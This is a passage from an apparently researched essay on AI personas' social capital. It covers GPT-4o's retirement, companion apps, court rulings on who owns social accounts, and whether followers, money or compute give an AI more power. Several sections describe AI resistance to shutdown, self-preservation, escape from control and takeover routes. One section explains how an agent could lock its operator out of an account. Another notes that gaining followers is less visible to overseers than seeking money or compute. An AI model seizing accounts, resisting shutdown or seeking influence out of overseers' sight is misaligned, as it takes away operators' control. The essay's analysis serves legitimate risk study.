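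In August 2025, these few users got OpenAI to reverse a decision within about a day. In February 2026 they posted more than at any other time in Wu's data, but OpenAI retired GPT-4o anyway. By then it had given two weeks' notice and made newer models warmer, and it could point to the 0.1%. Users' strong feelings seem to have kept GPT-4o available for about six more months.

Naito worries that attachment gives developers less time to correct or withdraw a model. The August reversal fits this concern, since OpenAI brought back a model known to flatter people. OpenAI did withdraw it once most users had moved on, but a model with a hundred times as many devoted users would be much harder to retire.

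### Had the model really changed?

The protesters knew which model they were talking to, so they may have found its replies colder because they expected them to be. Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations to AI developers, avoided this problem with a blind test. It paid 490 people to talk to GPT-4o and GPT-5 about subjects such as dating and grievances at work. Across 850 conversations, the evaluators preferred GPT-4o in 48%, preferred GPT-5 in 43% and had no preference in 9%.

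Surge AI calls this a clear preference, but if evaluators had no preference, a gap at least this large would still occur about one time in eight. An anonymous developer runs a public website where visitors vote on unlabelled pairs of answers. VentureBeat reports that a small majority of the people who posted their results had instead preferred GPT-5. These were volunteers who chose whether to publish their scores, so the result is weaker evidence than Surge AI's.

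The website's creator told both models to answer briefly and without formatting, because otherwise people could too easily tell which was which. This suggests that the difference in style was real. The instruction made the vote fairer but removed part of what people may have liked about GPT-4o.

A nearly even split can mean that people can't tell two models apart, or that they have strong, opposing preferences. Surge AI's evaluators seem closer to the second. They marked GPT-4o as too flattering in 9% of conversations and GPT-5 in 2%, and some enjoyed the warmth that others found dishonest. One felt that GPT-4o had sensed a vulnerability that GPT-5 had missed, while another thought that GPT-4o had added needless comfort to its answer to a practical question. We can't learn much about what one devoted user lost by averaging such different preferences.

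In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested the complaint that newer models lacked empathy. They wrote 14 difficult conversations, including one with a lonely retiree and one with a 17-year-old who discloses self-harm, and ran each five times on three models. An automated judge scored all 2,100 replies from 1 to 10.

| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
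| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Noticing a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The models' empathy scores barely differed. The newer models were better at detecting that someone was in danger. In the self-harm conversation, GPT-4o's detection score fell to 3.6 in the early turns, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. But GPT-4o more reliably refused to give advice that should come from a doctor. With a user who had panic attacks, it scored 9.7 for safe advice, compared with 7.6 for GPT-5-mini.

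Keeman and Keeman conclude that users mistook a change in caution for a loss of empathy. They also suggest that GPT-4o was less consistent, and that people remember its occasional moments of striking insight. O4-mini is a problem for the second idea, because its empathy scores varied even more and nobody campaigned to save it. Keeman and Keeman answer that few people used o4-mini for conversation.

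Their test probably couldn't have detected what the protesters missed about GPT-4o. The judge gave almost every reply about 9 for empathy, which leaves little room for one model to stand out. The first author's company built the judge, and nobody has yet compared its scores with those of human experts. The models also ran without ChatGPT's instructions or any user's saved memories, and GPT-5-mini is smaller than the GPT-5 that replaced GPT-4o. Surge AI's human evaluators, who talked to versions much closer to those in ChatGPT, did find GPT-4o more emotionally intelligent in some conversations.

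GPT-4o's admirers were probably right that its manner was different, though "empathy" may have been an imprecise word for the difference. Nobody has tested whether they could recognise the model blind. A researcher could give each of them two unlabelled models with the same saved memories and instructions, and ask which one was GPT-4o.

### When a companion changes or moves

The app Replika lets people create an AI companion and talk to it for months or years. In 2023 its maker removed erotic role-play. The app and its brand continued, but users treated the change as their companion's death, according to a case study that Lai summarises. Keeman and Keeman describe a Harvard Business School study by De Freitas and colleagues in which Replika users were more satisfied with their companion than with any human relationship except close family. About 37% called it a partner. After an abrupt update,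 users reported loss and betrayal.

To keep this kind of attachment, a company evidently has to preserve the companion's behavior as well as the name. We can't tell from the Replika case whether users cared about the underlying model, because a new model and a new filter on the old one could look exactly alike to them.

When Soulmate, another companion app, shut down completely, Jaime Banks studied how its users coped. According to Lai's summary of the study, some users thought of their companion as an idea or a body of data and tried to "reincarnate" it on another service. Others felt that it belonged to that one app and grieved as if it had died. Douglas and colleagues asked what an AI might identify with, and Soulmate's users came to different answers to much the same question about their companions.

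The people who rebuilt a companion elsewhere are the best evidence for trust in a character, since they gave up both the brand and the model. But some of these attempts may not have worked, so we would need to know how many people were still talking to the copy six months later.

Many GPT-4o users took the opposite view. One wrote of a companion called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Lai found few stories of people moving their companion to another service. Lai attributes this to users seeing their companions as tied to OpenAI's systems, which left protest as the only option. A simpler explanation is that Lai's data cover nine days, and subscribers had GPT-4o back for most of them. Wu's data continue for six weeks after the final retirement, and still only 2% of posts were mainly about alternatives. But people who had happily moved elsewhere would have had little reason to keep posting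 under #keep4o.

Users who stay loyal to a model version may still find that its character changes. OpenAI changed the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant in January 2026 but kept the version name, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

OpenAI accidentally ran a better experiment on characters when it retired GPT-4o. Customers can build custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT with their own name and instructions. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, custom GPTs that used a retired model moved automatically to the nearest newer one. Business and university customers kept GPT-4o in their custom GPTs until 3 April 2026, seven weeks after OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT for everyone else. OpenAI could compare how much people used the same characters with and without a change of model. If use fell only where the model had changed, users cared about the model,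 but if it hardly fell anywhere, the name and instructions were probably enough for them.

This comparison would still need care because a firm's employees may have to use the tool they are given, while hobbyists can stop at any time.

### What does the name add?

Researchers can isolate the effect of a name by putting different labels on the same model. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, did this with 403 American adults. Half read that they would talk to DiscoveryAI, a new American model, and half to ZhengheAI, a new Chinese one. But everyone talked to GPT-4o, which argued against their view on government surveillance or whether social media makes people stupid.

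Before the conversation, participants trusted the Chinese model's honesty and good intentions less than the American model's, but they didn't trust its competence less. After three rounds of debate, the Chinese model had changed their minds about as much as the American one had. Participants also conceded points and argued back at similar rates with both models. The researchers had excluded people who couldn't recall what they had read earlier in the experiment, so inattention is unlikely to explain the result.

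This experiment comes close to testing whether followers believe a persona because they trust it. Changing the name changed participants' initial trust but not how much the same arguments persuaded them. But both names were invented, so neither had a track record or past scandals. Participants were also paid to talk to whichever model they were assigned. Outside an experiment, people who distrust a Chinese chatbot may never open it, so a brand could strongly affect who starts a conversation while having very little effect on what happens during it.

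Labels affect which model people choose. In *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (2026), 365 British participants chose between two models with the same made-up name, one rated five stars for performance and the other three. Both were really GPT-4o mini. When participants saw only the stars, fewer than 5% chose the three-star model. When it was also labelled as using less energy, 39% did.

Those who chose the three-star model then reported lower satisfaction (a median of 5.33 compared with 6.00) and slightly lower quality. The researchers call this a placebo effect, in which people enjoyed the model less because they expected less of it. That is plausible, but participants chose their own model, and people who pick the greener option may be harder to please. Assigning the labels at random would separate the two explanations.

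If expectations do have this effect, some of the unhappiness with GPT-5 may have come from users knowing that it had replaced a model they were attached to. This would help explain why the public reaction was so one-sided even though blind evaluators were nearly evenly divided.

Neither experiment shows how a scandal affects trust in a known brand. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and blamed the code that gave the bot its instructions, not the underlying model. A user who accepted this explanation could still trust the model, while one who held the company responsible would have reason to avoid all its products.

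Grok's usage figures after the scandal would be hard to interpret. xAI launched a new model, Grok 4, a day after the worst posts, so curiosity about the launch could hide any loss of trust. The bot also answers people on X, where some may have used it because of the scandal. And xAI uses the name Grok for the model, the app and the character, so users who stayed could have been loyal to any of them.

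### Relying on a model you have learned to check

A person who relies on an AI for work may care little about its personality, but they learn where it makes mistakes. Bansal and colleagues showed in 2019 that updating to a more accurate model can therefore make the person and the AI perform worse together, if the new model makes mistakes where the person had learned to trust the old one.

Suppose the bookkeeping agent handles 100 invoices a week, ten of them from abroad. The old model gets all the domestic invoices right and all the foreign ones wrong. The client has noticed this and checks the foreign ones by hand, so all 100 end up correct. The operator then installs a model that gets every foreign invoice right but five domestic ones wrong. The model's own accuracy has risen from 90% to 95%. But the client still checks only the foreign invoices, so the combined accuracy of client and agent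 has fallen from 100% to 95%.

Bansal and colleagues proposed measuring how compatible an update is with what users have learned. Their score is the share of cases the old model got right that the new one also gets right. Here it is 85 out of 90, or 94%. A developer can train a model to score higher, though this may reduce its overall accuracy.

The client could also adapt by checking domestic invoices after finding a few errors in them. But the old mistakes were all in one easily recognised group, and if the new ones are scattered at random, the client has to check all 90 domestic invoices to find five errors. The new model would then save less labour than the old one, even though it is more accurate.

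Keeman and Keeman's results suggest that something similar could happen with personal advice. A user who had learned that GPT-4o nearly always said "ask your doctor" could describe symptoms to it without much risk of acting on a bad suggestion. The same habit would be riskier with GPT-5-mini, which was more willing to give advice but would also be more likely to notice an emergency. Which model is safer depends on the user as well as on the models' average scores.

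When users trust a tool without following which model runs it, a lack of protest after a model change can be a warning sign, because they may not have noticed the change. People who loved GPT-4o noticed within hours that it was gone. But a clerk who uses a custom GPT to sort invoices may see the same name in the same place the day after its model is replaced, and keep checking only the foreign invoices, even though the new model may make mistakes on others.

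Some people in Lai's sample were protecting this kind of practical knowledge. They had spent months learning the model's quirks and building their work around them, and a more capable replacement made much of that effort useless. Naito recommends that companies briefly run the old and new models side by side. This would soften the loss for attached users and let the clerk run last month's invoices through both models to see where the new mistakes are.

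## Who controls the audience: the AI, its operator or the platform?

GPT-4o's admirers could delay its retirement but not prevent it, because OpenAI decided which models ChatGPT offered. An AI persona with its own following depends on a developer, an operator and a platform, and each of these can take something away from the others.

### The login

Anyone who can change an account's password can lock everyone else out. The wedding-dress company JLM Couture accused its designer, Hayley Paige Gutman, of locking it out this way, according to National Law Review's *Virtual Tug-Of-War*.

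The e-mail address that can reset an account's password gives more control over the account than the password does. In March 2023 the energy-drink maker Vital Pharmaceuticals fired its founder and chief executive, Jack Owoc, and both sides claimed three social media accounts. Owoc agreed to give a court the passwords but couldn't find the one for TikTok. He couldn't reset it either, because he didn't know where TikTok was sending its confirmation e-mails. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of Florida, in its *Memorandum Opinion Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2023), recounts that he had to subpoena TikTok to learn that the e-mails were going to a Vital company address.

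An AI agent that runs its own account is in a similar position. Even if the agent changes the password, an operator who controls the recovery address can take the account back within minutes. To keep its audience against the operator's wishes, the agent would need sole control of the recovery address and somewhere to run where the operator couldn't switch it off.

### The name and the domain

OpenClaw, the program that runs many of Moltbook's agents, was originally called Clawdbot. In January 2026 Anthropic asked Peter Steinberger, who created the program, to change the name, which sounded like Claude. He renamed it Moltbot, and describes what happened next in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for OpenClaw*.

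When someone renames an account on X, anyone can take the old name. Steinberger therefore had an empty account ready to claim his old name as soon as he renamed his main account. Somebody else took the name in the five seconds between his two clicks. He then mistakenly renamed his personal account on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and lost that name in about 30 seconds. He lost a third name, on a site where programmers download software packages, during a one-minute upload.

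The thieves used the names to advertise crypto tokens and spread malicious software. They claimed that Steinberger was involved in the tokens, as Okoth (2026) reports in *ClawdBot Creator Disowns Crypto After Scammers Hijack AI Project Rebrand*. He denied it, and Protos' *Clawdbot creator Peter Steinberger* quotes him as saying, "I will never do a coin."

An X account keeps its followers when its name changes, so Steinberger kept his followers. The thieves gained the people who clicked an old link or typed the old name and had no reason to doubt what they found.

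Trademark law let Anthropic cut Steinberger off from more of his visitors without ever having had any of his passwords. He says he had to give the company the old domains and could not redirect people to the new site. Anyone who used an old address would get an error page, and might then search for the project and land on a malicious copy.

Friends at X and GitHub helped Steinberger repair the damage, which took GitHub a few hours and X about a day. He says he had those friends because he already had something of a following. An unknown operator might have waited much longer. Almost nothing went wrong during the next renaming, to OpenClaw. He kept the new name secret, invented decoys and paid $10,000 for a business account on X so that he could claim a handle unused since 2016.

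### The money and the model

Whoever holds the payment account collects the audience's money but can't speak to the audience. Andy Ayrey controlled both Truth Terminal's wallet and its login. If two different people had controlled these, the one with the login could have asked followers to send money to a new wallet, and the one with the wallet could have stopped paying for the computers Truth Terminal ran on.

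A bank requires a legal person's name on an account, but a cryptocurrency wallet needs only a secret key. If only the agent had that key, it could receive gifts its operator couldn't spend. It would have to store the key on a computer, though, and whoever ran the computer could probably read it.

The developer can't take the followers either, but can withdraw the model that writes the posts. OpenAI acted against the mayoral chatbot VIC before voting began in Cheyenne. An operator can reduce this risk by choosing a model whose weights anyone can download, as Ayrey did. Otherwise, an operator who loses access has to move the persona to another company's model and hope that followers accept the change.

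### The platform

In July 2023 Twitter renamed itself X and took the handle @x from a user called Gene Hwang, whose followers could then find him at @x12345678998765. The company preserved his account data and offered him merchandise, an office tour and a meeting with management, according to MPR News (2023). Hetzner (2023) reports that the company's e-mail essentially described the handle as X's property, although Twitter had pledged not to confiscate accounts unless there might be a trademark problem.

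Users have little legal protection against this. In 2022 the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for US states, adopted rules for digital property that one person can control exclusively. According to the bankruptcy court, the drafters left out social media pages because platforms' licences typically don't give any user exclusive control.

A platform can also remove an account just because an AI runs it, as Reddit did with one of the AI Village's agents. An operator can limit the damage by collecting followers' e-mail addresses. With those addresses, the newsletter persona could keep writing to its subscribers after X suspended it.

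### Two rulings on who owns an account

When two people or companies other than the platform claim the same account, a court may have to decide between them. US courts have rarely done so, and in two recent cases they used quite different tests.

Vital's case came first. The company was in bankruptcy and wanted to sell its business, including three accounts whose names combined its Bang Energy brand with "CEO". Owoc argued that they promoted his own persona. A Texas court had ruled in 2015 that an account with a company's name presumably belongs to the company. The Florida court thought this rule was out of date, because it could give influencers' accounts to the brands they advertise. It proposed three steps instead:

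1. **Documents.** If a contract, a staff handbook or the platform's terms show that one party owns the account, the court presumes that this party does.
2. **Control over access.** The court asks whether one party, apart from the platform, has the exclusive power to enter the account and keep others out. A party with both documents and control wins outright.
3. **Use.** Otherwise the court looks at who created the account, its name and what it promotes. It also asks whether followers would think they were still following the same account if one side had to remove its name, logo or likeness.

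Neither side had documents that clearly established ownership of the social media accounts. Vital's handbook gave the company ownership of its employees' "inventions" but did not define these to include such accounts. Neither side had exclusive control either, since Owoc had shared the passwords and let employees post without his approval.

The decision therefore depended on how the accounts were used. Owoc and his wife had submitted 284 recent posts as evidence, and the court sorted them itself. It found that 206 advertised or showed Bang products, and that about another 15% were subtle marketing, such as fitness advice in the company's style. Only about 20 were purely personal. The court ruled for Vital in June 2023.

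Gutman's case had the opposite outcome. She opened a Pinterest account in 2011 and an Instagram account in 2012, shortly after joining JLM, and colleagues helped her manage them, according to Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Courts Still Have No Clue How to Determine Who Owns Social Media* (2024). The accounts gained well over a million followers, according to her law firm, Haynes Boone (2024). The trial court at first gave JLM control of them, using a six-factor test it had invented.

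In January 2024 the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, rejected that approach. It held that courts should treat an account like other property, by asking who first owned it and whether that owner validly transferred it. Later use of the account does not affect who first owned it.

Dechert's *From Creation to Control* (2024) reports that when the case returned to the trial court, the judge found that Gutman had opened the accounts in her own name and at least partly for personal use. Her contract gave JLM her designs, drawings, sketches and similar work, but the judge was not persuaded that this covered social media accounts. JLM also could not show that the accounts had been transferred to it. Because the ruling concerned only a temporary order, the judge decided that JLM was unlikely to prove ownership but did not finally settle who owned the accounts.

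Six days later Gutman paid JLM $263,000 for the accounts and the associated intellectual property, or less than 26 cents per follower. This is a poor guide to what followers are worth, because she would probably have won the accounts anyway and the payment also ended a lawsuit with several other claims.

Both tests favor people who put their agreements in writing, but without a contract, the tests could produce different winners. Suppose a freelancer opens an account for a company's AI persona in the freelancer's own name, and the persona then promotes the company's products for two years. The Florida court would weigh those two years of posts heavily, while the Second Circuit would disregard them and ask whether the freelancer had ever transferred the account.

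### What if the AI opened the account?

Neither court considered whether an AI could be an owner. Under both tests, the owner must be able to own property, and an AI that is not a legal person can't. If the newsletter persona registered its own account, it could not be the original owner in the Second Circuit's sense, and nobody could transfer the account to it later. A court would presumably treat the operator as having used software to open the account.

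The Florida test leads to much the same result. The court presumes that whoever has exclusive control of an account owns it. An agent that alone knew the password would have more exclusive control than Owoc did, but it could not be the owner. The test also gives weight to a person's interest in their own name and likeness. Someone else has usually invented an AI persona's name and face, so these would count in favour of that person or company.

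An AI can therefore control an account in practice but not by right. That control can last for a while. BNN Bloomberg (2023) reports that the Owocs missed the deadline for giving up their passwords, and that the judge later awarded $63,517 in legal fees for enforcing the order. The judge had also warned Owoc of fines of $25,000 a day over posts that attacked the court. Such penalties would have no direct effect on a program with no money of its own. If an agent locked out its operator, the obvious solution would be to ask the platform to reset the account.

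A foundation like the one Ayrey set up can own accounts, and so could the "algorithmic corporation" that Arbel and colleagues propose. Either arrangement would let a persona keep its audience if its creators fell out with one another, but the platform could still remove the account.

### Selling a good name

An owner can sell a persona's account along with its files and memory, and the followers may never find out. In Kreps's model, being able to sell a name keeps sellers honest, and it doesn't matter who buys the name because all sellers are alike.

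Tadelis (1999), in *What's in a Name?*, considers a market in which a firm's name is its only asset, some sellers do better work than others, and customers can't see when a name changes hands. Tadelis proves that there will always be trade in names, and that good sellers can never be the only buyers of good names.

*Selling Reputation When Going out of Business* (Hakenes and Peitz, 2004) argues that a good seller can build a reputation without help and a bad one can't. This affects what each would pay for a well-known name. Suppose, for example, that an agent with a well-known name earns 100 per period and one with a new name earns 60. Buying the well-known name then adds 40 to the buyer's earnings in the first period, regardless of the quality of its work.

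Income in the second period depends on how customers judge. If they look at a long public record, good work might raise a new name's income to 90, so buying the old name adds only 10. Bad work might cut income to 20 under a new name but only to 80 under the old one, because hundreds of earlier ratings dilute the bad ones. Buying the old name therefore adds 60 for the bad operator.

If customers instead rely on their own last experience, a bad operator's earnings fall to 20 under either name. A good operator keeps earning 100 under the old name but would earn perhaps 70 under a new one, because finding customers takes time.

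| How customers judge | Buyer's work | Gain in period 1 | Gain in period 2 | Most the buyer would pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long public record | Good | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Long public record | Bad | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Own last experience | Good | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| Own last experience | Bad | 40 | 0 | 40 |

A bad operator outbids a good one for a long public record. But *Tadelis (2001)*, a summary of Tadelis's later work, notes that bad sellers can't be the only ones buying established names. If they were, customers would presumably stop paying extra for those names.

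The lower half of the table resembles Hakenes and Peitz's model, which they base on German doctors' practices. Patients always notice a new doctor, yet practices with many privately insured patients, who pay higher fees, still sell at a premium. They cite a guide for doctors which estimates that 30% of these patients leave after a change of doctor. In the model, good doctors outbid bad ones for a practice because they can keep its patients, so the patients are right to stay.

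Mailath and Samuelson (2000), in *Who Wants a Good Reputation?*, find that competent firms are most likely to buy an average reputation, in the hope of improving it, while incompetent firms prefer either a very good reputation that they can run down or a poor one. On this account, followers should worry most when the persona for sale has an excellent record.

The assumption that a sale goes unseen fits AI personas better than most human businesses, because a new operator with the same model, instructions and memory can produce the same kind of posts as the old one. On the ERC-8004 registry, anyone can see an agent's token move to a new owner, but the seller could instead hand over the wallet's secret key, and the registry would show no change. Some transfers are public. Willison (2026) reports Steinberger's announcement in February that he was joining OpenAI and planned to give OpenClaw to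 an independent foundation.

Customers also notice bad work sooner with some agents than with others. Readers of a comedy persona will know within days that the jokes have got worse, while a bookkeeping client may not find the errors until an audit. If this is roughly right, operators who plan to let quality fall will bid most for the agents whose work is hardest to check.

An operator can do something similar without selling anything, by putting a cheaper model behind a trusted persona. The new model gets the persona's good reputation without anyone having to buy it, whereas a careless buyer would at least have had to outbid careful ones. But the operator still has future income to lose, unlike a seller who has already left.

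An operator that can sell its name may also behave better before it leaves the market. In the earlier example, an operator about to close could steal 50 or collect one last fee of 5, so it would do better to stay honest if it could then sell the name for more than 45. But if the name is worth 50 to an honest buyer and a fresh start is worth 11, the buyer would pay at most 39, and theft would still earn the operator 6 more than honesty. If customers treated newcomers more harshly, a fresh start would be worth less, so an established name would sell for more and the operator would have less reason to steal before closing.

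Economists disagree about how well trade in reputations works. Hakenes and Peitz credit Mailath and Samuelson, and Tadelis's later work, with showing that such trade reduces the temptation to do poor work. Filipovich (2000) finds that trade in names did not improve results in various model economies and could make them worse.

### When a performer leaves the character

A virtual streamer is an animated online character that a human voices and moves. Virtual streamers are a useful human comparison because the character, the performer and the company can separate. Agencies often control the accounts and decide whether to approve the performer's projects, as We Got This Covered's *What Happened to V-Tuber Selentatsuki?* describes.

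Selen Tatsuki, a dragon character at the Japanese agency Nijisanji, had more than 800,000 YouTube subscribers and 130,000 Twitch followers at the start of 2024, according to Dot Esports. On 5 February the agency ended the performer's contract, citing repeated breaches of its rules. The performer, using another account, accused the agency of allowing bullying. Nijisanji closed Selen's channels and hid or deleted all the videos, Cambosa reports in *Selen Tatsuki, Top Nijisanji Talent, Terminated by Agency*. It also closed her paid membership and began to end merchandise sales, according to Siliconera's *Nijisanji Announces Selen Tatsuki Graduation*.

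The performer had an independent character, Dokibird, before she joined Nijisanji. Know Your Meme's *Selen Tatsuki / Dokibird* puts Dokibird's YouTube following at a little over 9,000 before 2024 and says that fans began to promote the channel as the dispute grew. Perry's *Selen Tatsuki alt account hits 250k subscribers within a day* reports that it passed 250,000 subscribers within a day of the termination.

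The 250,000 new subscribers equal nearly a third of Selen's peak on YouTube. Nijisanji had the character, the channel and the merchandise, which let it destroy Selen's audience but not keep it. Some of the new subscribers were probably curious about the scandal or wanted to show support, and subscribing is free, so we can't treat them all as loyal fans who moved. Nijisanji also didn't give Selen a new performer, so we don't know how many fans would have stayed for the character alone.

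Having fans had not made the performer rich either. Siliconera reports that on her return stream she said she had made no profit as Selen in 2023 and had spent 200,000 Canadian dollars while playing the role. She was surprised when her new manager suggested that sponsors could pay for such expenses.

An AI model is in a much weaker position with its operator than Dokibird was with her agency. She controlled an older account and could tell fans her side of the story. An AI model whose operator replaces it has no other account unless somebody has given it one, and it may not run again unless somebody starts it. When users of the Soulmate app tried to rebuild their companions elsewhere, they had to do all the work themselves.

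Followers of a model also find it harder to know whom to follow. Only one human played Selen, but the same model may be writing for thousands of other personas and answering questions under its own name. A fan could talk to that model the same day and find nothing of the character, because the operator still has the character's instructions and memory. A human who shaped the persona, kept copies of its files and is well enough known for followers to notice where they have gone is therefore best placed to repeat what Dokibird did.

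## How does social capital compare with money and compute as a route to power?

The risk of losing an audience doesn't by itself make social capital a weaker resource than money or compute (processing power, mostly on specialised chips called GPUs). An operator or a platform can cut an AI persona off from its followers in minutes, but a bank can freeze an account just as quickly, and a company that rents out chips can switch them off.

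### Why would an AI system want resources?

Researchers who worry about AI systems taking power usually argue that some resources help with almost any goal. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that even AI systems with harmless goals need careful design to avoid doing harm. His talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), gives the example of a robot that only wants to play chess and would resist being turned off, because it can't play chess when it is off. It would also try to get more space, time, free energy and matter. Omohundro's list of basic resources doesn't include human goodwill.

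In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) makes a similar argument, called "instrumental convergence", that agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones. In this argument, social standing is a reason humans want resources rather than a resource an AI would want. Bostrom notes that people often gather wealth to gain status and friends. An AI with no rivals would have no such motive, but it could still use more matter and energy to build computers, backups and defences.

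Trust matters more in another part of Bostrom's argument. An agent may miss out on good deals if nobody believes it will keep its promises, so it might change its goals to value keeping promises for its own sake, and let others check that it has done so. Bostrom otherwise expects agents to protect their goals, so trust would have to be very valuable to justify changing them.

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* names six abilities that could help an AI take over the world, according to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of one chapter. One is social manipulation, which could win human support and help the AI escape human control. Two others are hacking, which could let it steal hardware and money, and economic productivity, which could let it earn money.

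*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) treats compute, money, human labour and social influence as separate ways for an AI to gain power that its designers didn't intend it to have. An AI could get people to work for it through payment, promises, persuasion or threats. How much it needed them would depend on how automated factories, laboratories and power grids were. Carlsmith doesn't rank these routes, and stresses that an AI may seek power and fail to get it.

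Some philosophers doubt that the general argument can support so much. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that none of its leading defences establishes a version strong enough to support fears of an existential catastrophe. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, thinks it has some truth but may predict little, because we can't always tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. For example, an agent that wants to win an election might prefer a million followers to a million dollars, while one that wants to train a new model would take the money. Tarsney thinks the argument predicts more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, which no online persona has.

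The comparison between resources matters even if these critics are right, because an operator can tell an agent to collect followers, money or chips regardless of what the agent would do on its own.

### Influence that no AI seizes

AI systems could also gain influence without any of them trying to. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that economies and states need people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and pay for labour about 60%. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and they rely on most people obeying the law voluntarily. This dependence gives companies and governments reasons to keep people fairly content. If AI systems do more of the work, those reasons get weaker.

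AIs can gain power without planning to. Companies hand over decisions to AI because their competitors do, and states do the same because they fear falling behind other states. People turn to AI companions partly because few humans can offer limitless affection and patience. Some of these people then try to reduce the stigma against such relationships, which makes it easier for others to start them.

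People's trust in AI may give AI systems a lot of influence without giving any persona money or compute that it controls. For example, someone who asks a chatbot about a job, a quarrel and an election may let it affect all three decisions.

Followers would also become less valuable. Kulveit and colleagues compare an AI-powered state to countries funded by oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens. If most people lived on payments from such a state, they might have plenty of time to follow AI personas but little to offer them. Social capital should therefore be most useful to an AI early on, while people still control most of what it needs.

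*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while employers still needed human workers, people would keep much of their bargaining power, and an audience would keep its value.

### Seven differences

| | Social capital | Money | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fungibility | Low, with a different rate for each use | Very high | Fairly high, since the same chips can run many programs |
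| Speed of growth | Usually months or years, but sometimes days | Depends on earnings and gifts | Depends on the budget and on free chips |
| Storage | Fades without attention | Keeps well, apart from inflation | Unused hours are lost |
| Transfer between copies | Every copy with the same name can use it | Copies have to divide it | Copies have to divide it |
| Ease of seizure | Easy to block, hard to take over intact | Easy at a bank, harder with a secret key | Easy if rented |
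| Visibility to overseers | Follower counts are public, private trust is not | Banks keep records, and many blockchains are public | Large data centres are hard to hide |
| Need for human consent | Continuous | Mainly when someone earns or spends it | Continuous if rented, and for power and repairs |

Baldwin's point about fungibility implies that money is the most fungible of the three, but compute is closer to money than to an audience. An operator can use a chip to write posts today and analyse data tomorrow. Chips also have published prices, while followers have no comparable price. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) tracks the hourly rates of 17 GPU models across 75 providers.

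Social capital has an advantage when an AI runs as many copies. Ten copies would have to split $1,000 between them, but they can all benefit from the whole reputation of a well-liked account if they post from it. A persona's manner can also spread to another company's model. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes became "Sydney", an emotionally volatile character that went viral. Kulveit and colleagues report that accounts of Sydney entered the training data of later models, and that a few lines of text can make Meta's Llama 3.1 behave like Sydney. Bing's users did not move to Llama as a result, so the character spread much more easily than its audience did.

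An AI may also be able to gain followers with less risk of alarming anyone than if it sought money or compute. Carlsmith gives the example of a laboratory that notices an AI trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts the AI down. The same laboratory would probably be pleased if the AI became popular with customers. Overseers can see how many followers a persona has, but not how many would send money or break a rule if it asked them to.

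Money and compute also depend on human cooperation. In the discussion below *Superintelligence 8*, one reader imagines a trading AI that gathers trillions of dollars. Another replies that the world would close the stock markets rather than let one trader become so dominant. An AI could find its fortune worth much less if enough people refused to trade with it, though they would be unlikely to refuse over a modest sum.

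### What agents earn and what chips cost

Agents have earned very little money so far. The most successful shop in the AI Village's 2025 contest made $126 profit. Agents in the ERC-8004 registry on the Base blockchain had received a median of $0.70 by May 2026. At the latest prices, $126 would rent one H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, for 32 hours, and $0.70 would rent it for 11 minutes.

More capable agents could soon earn much more. Reid and colleagues report that agents have improved fastest at software engineering, where tests reveal mistakes quickly, and struggle more in fields such as law, where only a qualified person can check the work. This suggests that an unknown agent could first earn money by writing software, because customers can test a program without having to trust whoever wrote it. Clients who can't judge legal advice have to rely on the adviser's reputation.

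Sarı puts the median price of renting an H100 chip in November 2026 at $3.92 an hour, and the newer B300 at $9.32. These are on-demand prices, which don't require a long commitment. Customers who reserve a B300 in advance pay a median of $5.02 an hour. Prices also differ between providers. IntuitionLabs lists the H100 at $10.00 an hour from Oracle, and the cheapest version of the chip from $1.99 at Runpod, a smaller company.

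A buyer with enough money may still fail to get chips. In early November, only 30% of H100 listings and 10% of B300 listings were confirmed as available, though many of the others gave no stock information. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* compares renting a large cluster to buying drugs. SemiAnalysis also introduces AI laboratories to companies with chips to rent, so contacts can help a buyer who has the money but can't find a seller.

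An AI also needs an account, and many conventional platforms check who their customers are. Sharp and colleagues describe banks and cloud providers as gatekeepers that decide what agents can do. Gatta and colleagues note that the x402 payment system lets software buy computation with stablecoins, crypto tokens that usually track the dollar. An agent that held the key to a wallet could pay this way without a bank account, but the company renting out the chips could still insist on a human customer.

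### From followers to chip-hours

Truth Terminal's figures from October 2024, combined with chip prices from November 2026, show how much disappears on the way from fame to compute:

1. The persona's wallet held just under $500,000, or 0.2% of the market value of GOAT, the token it had made famous.
2. If selling the tokens had cost about 4% of their value, as in the earlier estimate for a holding of similar size in 2026, roughly $480,000 would have remained before tax.
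3. At $3.92 an hour, $480,000 rents an H100 for 122,000 hours, enough to run 14 of them for a year. At Oracle's price, it would run five or six.
4. Andy Ayrey controlled the wallet, so the persona could not have rented a single chip without him.

The GOAT that had made up most of the wallet lost so much value that, if sold in August 2026, it would have paid for only nine months of one H100.

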